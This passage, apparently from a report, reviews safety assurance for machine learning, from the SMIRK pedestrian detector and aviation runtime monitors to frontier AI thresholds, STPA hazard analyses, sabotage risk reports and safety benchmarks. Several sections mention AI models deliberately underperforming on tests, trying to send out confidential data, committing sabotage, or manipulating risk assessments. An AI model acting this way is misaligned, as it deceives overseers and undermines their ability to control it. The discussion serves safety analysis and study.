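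Hawkins and colleagues require limits on robustness as well as performance, so a detector has to detect people in any pose. They also point out that some mistakes matter more than others. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than misreading it as 70.

The link between the loss and the test is weakest at this stage. SMIRK's accuracy target of 93% came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked in simulation that the target was good enough for SMIRK, but they didn't derive it from an acceptable number of injuries.

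Data management, the third stage, covers whether the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Completeness is hard to achieve even for a small task. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations of 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction.

The team also has to keep separate data sets for development, internal testing and final verification. Developers who could see the verification pictures might fix the system's errors on those pictures without fixing the general weakness that caused them. SMIRK's developers trained it on three computer-generated adults, two men and a woman. The verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data.

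In the fourth stage, the developers train candidate models, choose one and record their reasons. The choice includes a threshold for how confident the detector must be. SMIRK's developers set theirs at 0.448 to limit false detections. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes cost-sensitive learning, which accounts for how much worse some mistakes are than others. If hitting a person is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, and the detector's probabilities are accurate, the car should brake at any probability above 1/101, or about 1%. The factor of 100 is a value judgement, so the people responsible for the system should approve it rather than leave it to whoever trains the model.

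People independent of the developers carry out the fifth stage, verification. They can use tests, mathematical proof or both. A proof might show that the detector's output for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues note that this gives little evidence of how well the detector works in rain.

In the last stage, deployment, engineers install the component, test the whole system, and monitor whether assumptions such as daylight hold. They also list the mistakes they expect the component to make and design the rest of the system to tolerate them. For example, the software can keep track of a pedestrian who disappears behind a lamp post for a few frames.

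### What the SMIRK tests found

SMIRK has a guard that rejects images unlike its training data. The guard is a second neural network, an autoencoder, which compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is poor, the guard treats the object as an anomaly and SMIRK doesn't brake for it. Borg and colleagues report this behavior on the verification data.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the guard |
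|---|---|---|---|
| Images with the pedestrian correctly located, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with the pedestrian missed, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with its guard meets every requirement. This conclusion holds for the last row only because the test was more lenient than the written requirement.

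The guard also solved a smaller problem than the table suggests, because a detection counts as false if the detector's box overlaps too little with the true outline, even if there is a person inside it. Of the detector's 330 false detections within 80 metres, about half were pyramids and half were children with badly fitting boxes, for whom braking would have been correct. The detector mistook pyramids for pedestrians in about 0.1% of images, which is roughly the limit. Removing these errors with the guard caused SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in 2,762 more images.

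All of those additional misses were within 50 metres, and the per-group results show that 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. Each test figure appears in about 30,700 images at that range, so SMIRK missed the worker in more than 8% of them, above the 7% limit, and missed the child in 0.8%. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, who had the most misses overall, but not for the worker. The guard was trained on images of three people in casual or office clothes, and it probably treated the worker's clothes as an anomaly. A team that started from the losses would have had a reason to check the worker, because road workers are often in the road.

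A single missed image does little harm if SMIRK recognises the person in the next one. But once the guard rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so one wrong rejection can cancel the braking altogether. SMIRK braked for the worker in all four of the main system tests that included him, but a system that failed 8% of the time would still have a 72% chance of passing all four.

Another weakness of the system tests was that SMIRK only had to start braking to pass, although the team also recorded impact speeds. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, but the car hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the car slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at 15.99 metres per second after approaching at 16. That collision may have been unavoidable, but a second of hard braking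 should have reduced the speed by much more.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. Every object on the simulated road had to be scripted, so the detector was exposed to very few kinds of object other than pedestrians. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature. The guard was so unreliable at close range that the team turned it off within 10 metres. SMIRK also missed about 22% of pedestrians at the edge of the picture. The team left out deliberate attacks and warned against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The team's openness is still valuable, because outsiders could not have found the problem with the construction worker from averages alone.

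### From the detector to the whole vehicle

AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements and assumes that they are correct. If the requirements overlook a case, such as a woman pushing a bicycle, a team can complete all six stages and produce excellent evidence that the component meets the wrong requirement.

York's companion method, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), covers this earlier work. The University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022) described it as the first detailed process for creating a safety case for a whole autonomous system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which adapts SACE for trains, describes eight stages that teams repeat as the design develops. Teams derive the safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment, and can use a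 method such as STPA to help find the hazards. The latest version is Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*.

Decisions about the whole system can also make the detector's task easier, as the cap on the shuttle's speed does. If the shuttle slowed to 1.5 metres per second in fog, it would need 1.3 metres to stop, and a detector that could recognise people no more than 5 metres away would be good enough.

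### Assure the component, or guard it?

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby discuss a related choice in *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024): a team can gather evidence that the learned component is trustworthy, or it can put little trust in the component and guard it with simpler parts that engineers understand thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby see a continuum between these approaches and concentrate on guarding, because they think engineers cannot feasibly understand a neural network as well as a critical part normally requires.

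A guard for the shuttle might be a laser scanner and a short program that brakes if any solid object is closer than the stopping distance. The program doesn't have to work out whether the object is a person. Engineers can read all of its code and test the scanner against measured distances. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends building guards without learned components so that they can be checked this way, because engineers need more confidence in a guard than in the sensor it protects against.

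Guarding can also reduce testing. Suppose the target is one failure in a million encounters, and the shuttle hits someone only if the detector and the scanner both fail. If they fail independently, each can fail as often as once in 1,000 encounters and the shuttle will still meet the target. Showing that each device is this reliable takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, compared with 3 million for a detector on its own.

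But if heavy rain blinds both devices in one encounter out of 10,000, the pair fails about 100 times as often as the target allows. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls for an analysis of such common causes of failure, including a sensor and guard's reliance on similar input data. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends diverse parts and several layers of defence, so that safety depends less on any one learned component.

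The main argument for assuring the learned component directly is that simple guards can't make some of the necessary judgements. The scanner can't distinguish a carrier bag from a toddler, so the shuttle would stop for both. It also can't predict that a boy on the pavement is about to run after his ball.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes how to estimate a classifier's reliability. Engineers divide its possible inputs into small regions and estimate how often each occurs and how often the classifier is wrong there. They multiply the two figures for each region and add up the results. Suppose 99% of the shuttle's pictures are clear, with an error rate of 0.1%, and 1% are foggy, with an error rate of 20%. The total is 0.099% + 0.2%, or about 0.3%, and fog causes two-thirds of it. If the team has estimated the amount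 of fog correctly, it learns where to improve the detector. The researchers warn against studying a component's safety apart from the system around it.

Sometimes no simple guard can assess the situation, as with the boy and his ball. The town could change the situation by fencing the pavement, or by slowing the shuttle to walking pace beside it, until the scanner is good enough. It could also add a second learned component with a different sensor and an easier task, such as a thermal camera that detects anything warm. The engineers would then need evidence about both components and what might make them fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest dividing the operating conditions into narrow sets, because it is easier to assess a component for one quiet street than for a whole town. If none of this works, the town should leave that street off the route.

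In uncertain cases, a guard also has to default to whichever action is safer for its system. SMIRK's guard cancels the braking and leaves the decision to the driver, while the scanner stops the shuttle. A driverless shuttle needs the scanner's approach, even though it means more stops for passengers.

### Measuring assurance while the system runs

Asaadi and colleagues combined the two approaches on their taxiing aircraft, whose neural network estimates its distance from the runway's centreline. They calculated an assurance measure, which is the probability that the aircraft was actually within 2 metres of the line. In an earlier paper, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2019), they measured only the uncertainty in the network's estimate. But an aircraft can leave the line even when the estimate is accurate, so the assurance measure also accounts for how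 the aircraft moves.

The calculation uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables that conditional probabilities link within each time step and from one step to the next. It divides the runway's width into nine strips and works out how likely the aircraft is to be in each. It combines three kinds of information:

- where the aircraft probably was one step earlier
- the neural network's previous estimates of position and heading, which determined the steering
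- what the current camera image suggests about the position, according to 280 decision trees that the researchers trained separately

The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven strips within 2 metres of the line. The model can also predict six steps ahead, or about two seconds, a period based on how long the aircraft takes to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit.

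The aircraft's software used the measure to choose between continuing, slowing down and stopping. If the probability of being outside the limit reached 30%, the software no longer treated the 2-metre claim as true. Engineers chose 30% by judgement, to balance the danger of leaving the runway against the drawbacks of stopping too often.

In a flight simulator, the team tested a neural network trained only in clear weather. Under an overcast sky, the network's estimates detected 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was more than 2 metres from the line, while the assurance measure detected 99%. The measure also raised false alarms in 20% of the cases within that limit. In clear weather, the measure detected 80% of the violations and the network's estimates detected 20%.

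This is good evidence that a second model can catch the first model's mistakes, at least in simulation. However, the second model is also learned, and its decision trees use the same camera as the neural network, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both.

### Where the standards start

ISO 21448 covers harm that road vehicles cause without any part malfunctioning, as when a working camera fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun. It does not cover deliberate attacks. Borg and colleagues used a draft of the standard before ISO published it in 2022. Under the standard, engineers start with hazards and look for conditions that could trigger them. They test the hazardous scenarios they know about, search for unknown ones, and change the design if too much risk remains.

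ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) had listed it as in development. Engineers derive requirements for the AI from the vehicle's safety requirements, then use evidence about data, training, testing and operation to show that the AI meets them. The process therefore starts with hazards and ends with performance figures, much as in AMLAS.

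UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists many hazards and other topics for it to address, but it sets no minimum level of performance on the road. Companies also have to track indicators that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. For the shuttle, one indicator could be how often the detector loses sight of a person for more than 0.3 seconds.

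In aviation, the early safety assessment of each function determines how rigorous the later work has to be. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adds "learning assurance", which covers the data, the training and the evidence that performance will hold under specified conditions. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's first usable guidance, for AI that assists a person. In 2024 EASA extended the guidance to AI that works in a team with people, and in November 2025 it proposed more formal rules. In its guidance, EASA also expects each system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions for which it was assured.

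US defence testers start closer to the capability-driven approach. Operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems is covered by a Pentagon manual from December 2024, DoDM 5000.101. Like other operational tests, these mainly assess whether a unit equipped with the system can carry out its mission. Hazards are handled separately under the military's system safety standard, so a project could have different teams produce the evidence on mission performance and the evidence on hazards.

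*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, combines the loss-driven and capability-driven approaches in one claim: within its defined scope, the system must achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks". A shuttle that stayed parked would not meet the claim because it would not achieve its intended outcomes, and a shuttle that ran on time but hit people would not meet it because the risk would be unacceptable.

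### Deciding what to test first

No team can run every test that these documents could justify. In *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) found plenty of research on testing learned components alone, but little on testing them inside a system or after deployment. Losses happen in those later stages, so most of the research missed the stages that matter most to a loss-driven project.

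*Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework* (Lanus, Meno and Freeman, 2025), a later paper from the same institute at Virginia Tech, proposes a way to plan tests around risk. A team lists the risks that AI introduces, then chooses the test methods and measurements that reduce them. The team looks for risks in the stages of the AI's life cycle, the problem it solves, the type of learning, and its interactions with people, other equipment and the environment. For the shuttle, the list might include someone tampering with the training pictures and a remote supervisor trusting the detector too much. A larger set of street pictures would not reduce the second risk, which needs a test with real supervisors.

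Lanus and colleagues also match the timing of tests to how often the system changes. One round of testing at the end of development may be enough for a system that stays the same. A system that is updated regularly needs regular tests, and one that learns during use needs almost continuous checks. If the shuttle's operator retrained the detector every night but tested it once a week, six of every seven versions would be used on passenger trips without being tested.

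TRAITES was still a proposal when it was presented in September 2025, with no results from a project that had used it. The slides also discuss when a team shouldn't use testing at all, such as when a design change would remove a risk more cheaply. For example, the town should fence the pavement if that costs less than testing whether the detector can predict when a child will run into the road.

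## Should assurance of general-purpose AI rest on capabilities or on losses?

To work out how often its detector could miss a pedestrian, the imaginary shuttle's engineers used the number of people who step close to the shuttle in a year and the number of late brakings the town would accept. The developer of a general-purpose AI model has no equivalent of the first number, because customers might use the same model to draft school newsletters, look for fraud in bank records or write software for a power station, and next year they will use it for things nobody has thought of yet.

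Developers can still list losses, such as mass death, stolen data or a wrecked power grid. But they struggle to connect those losses to the model, because much of what decides the outcome lies outside it. If a model gives the wrong dose for a medicine, the harm depends on whether a nurse or a novelist asked, and on whether a pharmacist checks the answer.

Some people compare general-purpose AI models to electricity, and argue that their makers can't foresee every consequence and aren't responsible for preventing them all. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), whose paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* covers the most advanced of these models, take the objection seriously but reply that regulators can specify which harms count. They think the case for holding developers to a limit is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company between the developer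 and the harm could be held accountable.

The largest developers have done something similar. They choose a few possible catastrophes, work out what abilities a model would need to contribute to one, and test for those abilities. A **capability threshold** is a level of dangerous capability at which the developer commits to added safeguards. The developer starts from a loss, but most of the evidence it then gathers is about an ability. Despite the name, this isn't capability-driven engineering, because nobody builds a model to reach the threshold.

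### How a threshold works

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first policy of this kind in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an article from a research centre on AI policy, explains that the company matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards needed to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable. It promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has the rule in its simplest form:

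1. Testers measure the model's dangerous capabilities and compare them with the next threshold.
2. If the model is far enough below the threshold, the company may release it with the existing safeguards.
3. If the model has passed the threshold, the company may release it once the stronger safeguards are in place and a further assessment has confirmed that it needs nothing more.
4. If the company can't put those safeguards in place immediately, it reduces the risk to an acceptable level by other means until it can.

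The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. For each threshold, it describes what a developer should be able to argue. Anthropic no longer tries to specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, because it thinks the field is changing too fast.

| Threshold | A model reaches it when | What the developer should argue |
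|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | It could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use one | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New types of chemical and biological weapon | It could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same, for well-funded groups too |
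| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out serious sabotage | It will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | It could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation | Stricter versions of the arguments above, covering hostile states and the company's own staff |

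Anthropic's safeguards for the first threshold include access controls, filters that screen for dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model.

The third threshold depends on how people use the model as well as on what it can do. A company could cross it without making the model more capable, by moving the model from a chat window to control of important servers. The threshold is therefore already partway to a loss-driven approach, in which engineers analyse the whole system.

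Part of the fourth threshold concerns progress doubling in speed, which Anthropic defines as one year bringing as much progress as two years used to. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, a year brings a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18, because yearly gains multiply. Anthropic doesn't have to observe progress at that speed, because expecting it is enough to meet this part of the threshold.

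Passing a threshold now has less definite consequences. Anthropic presents the right-hand column as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow all of them alone. It reasons that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the risk remaining after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision. Outside review is required only when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, asks for it. The newer policy addresses possible losses more directly, but it leaves more to the judgement of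 people whose company gains from going ahead.

Other developers use similar schemes. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" level for models that could open up new ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", with tests that give warning before a model reaches them so that the company has time to prepare.

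In the European Union, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues consider this threshold useful only as a first filter. Developers who sign the code must define tiers for each serious risk, mainly by what the model can do, and at least one tier must be above the model's present level. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words such as "moderate". Signatories therefore have to provide evidence about both capabilities and losses, but the requirements for capabilities are much more specific.

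### Setting a limit on the harm itself

A **risk threshold** is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of Britain's nuclear industry, where a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, a threshold might be that a model must not raise the probability of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a certain amount.

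The best argument for such limits is that dangerous capability is only one cause of harm. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, what resources they have, the developer's safeguards and how well everyone else has prepared. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post commenting on the company's report of that name, gives an example. Anthropic raised its assessment of its past chemical and biological risk after disclosing that it had missed a gap in one of its filters for eleven months. The models had not become more capable, so retesting their dangerous capabilities would not have revealed the problem.

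Koessler and colleagues add that measuring different risks in the same units, such as expected deaths, lets a company compare them and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Setting the limit beforehand also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk was found is acceptable.

The best argument for capability thresholds is that testers can check now whether a model completes a task, but nobody can know how many groups will try to misuse it next year. The risk of misuse is hard to estimate because there have been few serious incidents to learn from, and because companies know most about the models while governments know most about the attackers. An uncertain estimate is also easy to adjust until it falls below the limit. For loss of control, where people can no longer reliably restrict or stop an AI system, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control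 Risk* reports that every stage of the calculation fails. Researchers have no agreed way to divide the path to a loss into steps, no past catastrophes to count, and only immature tests of how a model tends to behave.

Other industries don't offer an obvious limit to adopt either. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year. Some of this variation is reasonable because the activities differ, but a factor of 100,000 leaves an AI developer with a wide choice of limits.

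They propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, maps how a model could lead to the harm, and then looks for the level of dangerous capability at which the risk would exceed that limit.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a developer accepts at most one additional billion-dollar cyberattack per century because of its model, or 0.01 a year. It estimates that 20 groups a year attempt such an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success. If every group can use the model, and the model raises that chance to *p*, the expected number of additional attacks per year is

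20 × (*p* − 0.001)

This stays within the limit as long as *p* is no more than 0.15%. If safeguards keep nine in ten groups from using the model, *p* can rise to 0.6%. The developer now has two thresholds for *p*. It needs the safeguards above 0.15% and better ones above 0.6%.

The weak point is the estimate of 20 groups. With 200 groups, the first threshold would be 0.105%, and with two it would be 0.6%. Testers also can't measure a rise from 0.1% to 0.15% in the success rate of such rare attacks. They have to test easier tasks instead, and someone has to judge what the scores imply about *p*.

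Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not settle them, at least until the estimates improve. A developer could keep a capability threshold that the calculation contradicts if it had good reason to distrust the calculation. This seems the right use for such uncertain numbers. The developer has to write down an estimate such as "20 groups", and an intelligence agency with better information can then correct it.

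Analysts must also specify whether the calculation covers the risk from one developer or from all of them. If ten developers each add 0.01 attacks a year, together they add one attack a decade, even though each stays within its own limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers could each behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. Anthropic's policy allows the company to argue that its own models add little to the total risk from all developers' models. If that argument plays a major part in a decision, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report.

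### Hazard analysis of the system around the model

STPA lets developers study losses without estimating probabilities. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, observes that developers' published frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method for finding hazards. His study and two later ones applied STPA to advanced AI.

| Study | System | Losses |
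|---|---|---|
| Mylius | An AI company whose staff use a model for research that involves confidential code | Six, all to the company: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and ability to operate |
| Barrett and colleagues | People overseeing a process that contains AI, such as an intelligence agency's monitoring of chats for bomb plots | A bomb explodes in a crowded area |
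| *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* | A typical AI company with an internal coding agent, reconstructed from public documents | Six, all to the company: intellectual property, ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing and human control over its code and infrastructure |

Mylius began with other researchers' outline of a safety case for the same kind of company, and looked for causes of loss that they hadn't made explicit. He concentrated on the loss of intellectual property. One command he analysed was the order to shut the model down after it tries to send out confidential data. The order is unsafe if it comes too late, so he asked why staff might delay it. In his scenario, they detect the attempt but keep the model running because the research is urgent and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. Testing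 the model could not have revealed this cause, because it lies in the company's chain of command.

His list of unsafe commands also includes leaving the model shut down for longer than necessary, because the company would lose research. Because he counted productivity as an asset, the analysis covers capability as well as protection.

Mylius demonstrated STPA on a hypothetical company and followed only four unsafe commands through to detailed scenarios. The earlier researchers hadn't meant their outline to be exhaustive, so the additional causes he found are weaker evidence for STPA than if he had compared it with a finished safety case. He also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. He recommends that an AI company run a small trial, and cites one at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found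 defects, and correcting them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Barrett and colleagues produced a table of prompts to help analysts think of AI-related causes. In one of their scenarios, the people in charge underestimate a model's abilities and give it safeguards designed for something weaker. In another, they overestimate it and rely on it for a job it can't do. A capability threshold protects against only the first mistake. In the intelligence agency example, plotters might adopt a new code that the model doesn't understand, and a bomb could go off even though the model was far below any threshold.

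The study covers a single control loop with people in charge, during normal operation. It leaves out groups of interacting AI systems and doesn't compare STPA with other methods. The researchers say the framework isn't meant to determine whether anyone should train or deploy more advanced systems. Their list of losses in the agency example is very short. The study mentions false alarms only in passing, although people whom the police wrongly arrest and innocent people whose private messages the agency reads also suffer losses.

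The 2026 study added two other methods to STPA. For the first, the researchers read developers' published frameworks as if they were an early design, and checked whether every command had someone to give it and feedback to guide that person. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents name someone who can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who can pause or restrict its use later. Companies may well have such a person and not have said so publicly, so this is evidence about what outsiders can check rather than what companies do.

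The second method was Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which reflects his interest in ordinary work. Analysts use it to look for ways a system could become dangerous while everybody does their job acceptably. For example, a company could replace a model overnight but keep the monitoring it had adjusted to the old one. The same pressure to work faster could also lead staff to gradually allow more exceptions to several safeguards at once.

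In the STPA part of the study, the researchers identified a similar hazard, where the safeguards don't match the model's actual abilities or independence. The corresponding constraint requires the company to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. This is very close to a capability threshold, although the researchers derived it from a list of losses. Testing before release isn't enough to meet the constraint, because a mismatch can develop while the model is in use.

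The researchers had no operational data, so they couldn't confirm that any of these problems occurs, and they chose not to rank them. They used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and group them into 35 general types, which they describe as candidates rather than a complete list. Hollnagel's method also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't cover a model that deliberately works against its safeguards.

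Neither study of AI companies lists anyone's death as a loss. The 2026 researchers explain that society is a separate stakeholder and that including its losses would make the analysis too diffuse to produce useful requirements. This is a real drawback of starting from losses, because the results can be no broader than the list. A company could trace all its constraints to losses of its own code, revenue and reputation, and none to the death of someone outside the company. The developers' frameworks do better here because their thresholds start from catastrophes that harm other people, and an STPA team could take its first losses from those frameworks.

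### Arguments that a model is not able to do harm

The simplest safety case for a general-purpose model is that it can't cause the harm in question. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer identifies ways a model could contribute to serious harm, chooses test tasks as proxies for the necessary skills, and gives the model a fair chance to complete them. If the model fails, the developer argues that it lacks the dangerous capability.

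Assurance based on what a model can't do doesn't require anyone to predict who will use the model or what the model will try to do. A model that couldn't help with an attack would be harmless in that respect even if criminals stole it.

Testing can prove that a model can do something, but not that it can't. If a model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the 3/*n* rule lets testers claim with 95% confidence that it succeeds less than 3% of the time. A model with a 0.5% chance of success on each attempt would have a 61% chance of failing all 100, yet someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 99% chance of at least one success. The testers may also have used worse instructions or tools than a determined user would, or the model may have deliberately done badly.

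These arguments also become outdated, because the next model will usually be more capable and the present one may improve if someone gives it better tools or further training. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at tasks that take an expert 320 hours, and its model can manage tasks of up to 40 hours. If the length of task its models can manage doubles every four months, they will reach the threshold after three doublings, or a year. If it doubles every two months, they will reach it in six months, which is the longest interval Anthropic allows between Risk Reports.

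Successive reviews by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, show how quickly such a case can weaken. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Anthropic extended the argument to future models only within a stated scope, so it had already allowed for the argument to stop applying at some point.

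In its next report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this claim. By August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but models were scoring so near the maximum on its best task-based tests that the results could no longer support a claim that the models were unable to do the work.

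In October 2026 METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because their abilities were limited. Similarly, a town could reasonably judge its shuttle safe because the motor can't exceed walking pace, but it would need a different reason once it bought a faster motor.

In its policy, Anthropic expects its argument about sabotage to change in a similar way. The argument may at first be simple and rely heavily on what models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the company expects to need restrictions on what models can access, monitoring, and evidence that models don't tend to deceive or sabotage. The first two depend on the system around the model, where STPA is most useful. A developer that waits for its tests to saturate before starting that analysis will do it late, under the pressure that Leveson describes in her account of the Nimrod.

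More capable models also make the evidence less reliable. Anthropic points out that by the time models can automate research, they may be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment. Reviewers would then have to consider whether a model had manipulated the results.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Once a model can do harm, developers need evidence about how it behaves. They often use benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. A rising score on a safety benchmark may mean only that the model has become better at tests, not that losses are becoming less likely.

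Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether language models with greater general ability also score better on safety benchmarks. They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to combine each model's results on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and factual knowledge, into one score. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated closely, including popular tests of truthfulness and of moral knowledge. A developer could therefore report better safety results by training a larger model, without doing any additional work on safety.

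More capable models, by contrast, did worse on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, because they had more of that knowledge. So a developer's choice of benchmarks can determine whether its new model appears safer or more dangerous than the old one.

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate closely with general capabilities. If a more capable model gives fewer wrong answers about medicines, fewer patients will be harmed, whether or not the improvement came from safety research. The correlation matters more for losses that a model could cause by using its capabilities. A model that scores well on a test of moral knowledge must know what people consider wrong, but it could still act badly.

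Weak links between a test and what it is supposed to measure also occur outside safety. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found widespread problems of this kind. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models.

Better-designed tests can separate ability from behaviour. In 2025, Ren and other researchers released *The MASK Benchmark*, which measures honesty separately from accuracy. They first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then give it a reason to say something else. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's own belief, so honest mistakes don't count. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The honesty score is the relevant one for a safety case that relies on a model's reports about its own work, and developers can't expect that score to improve just because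 their models become more capable.
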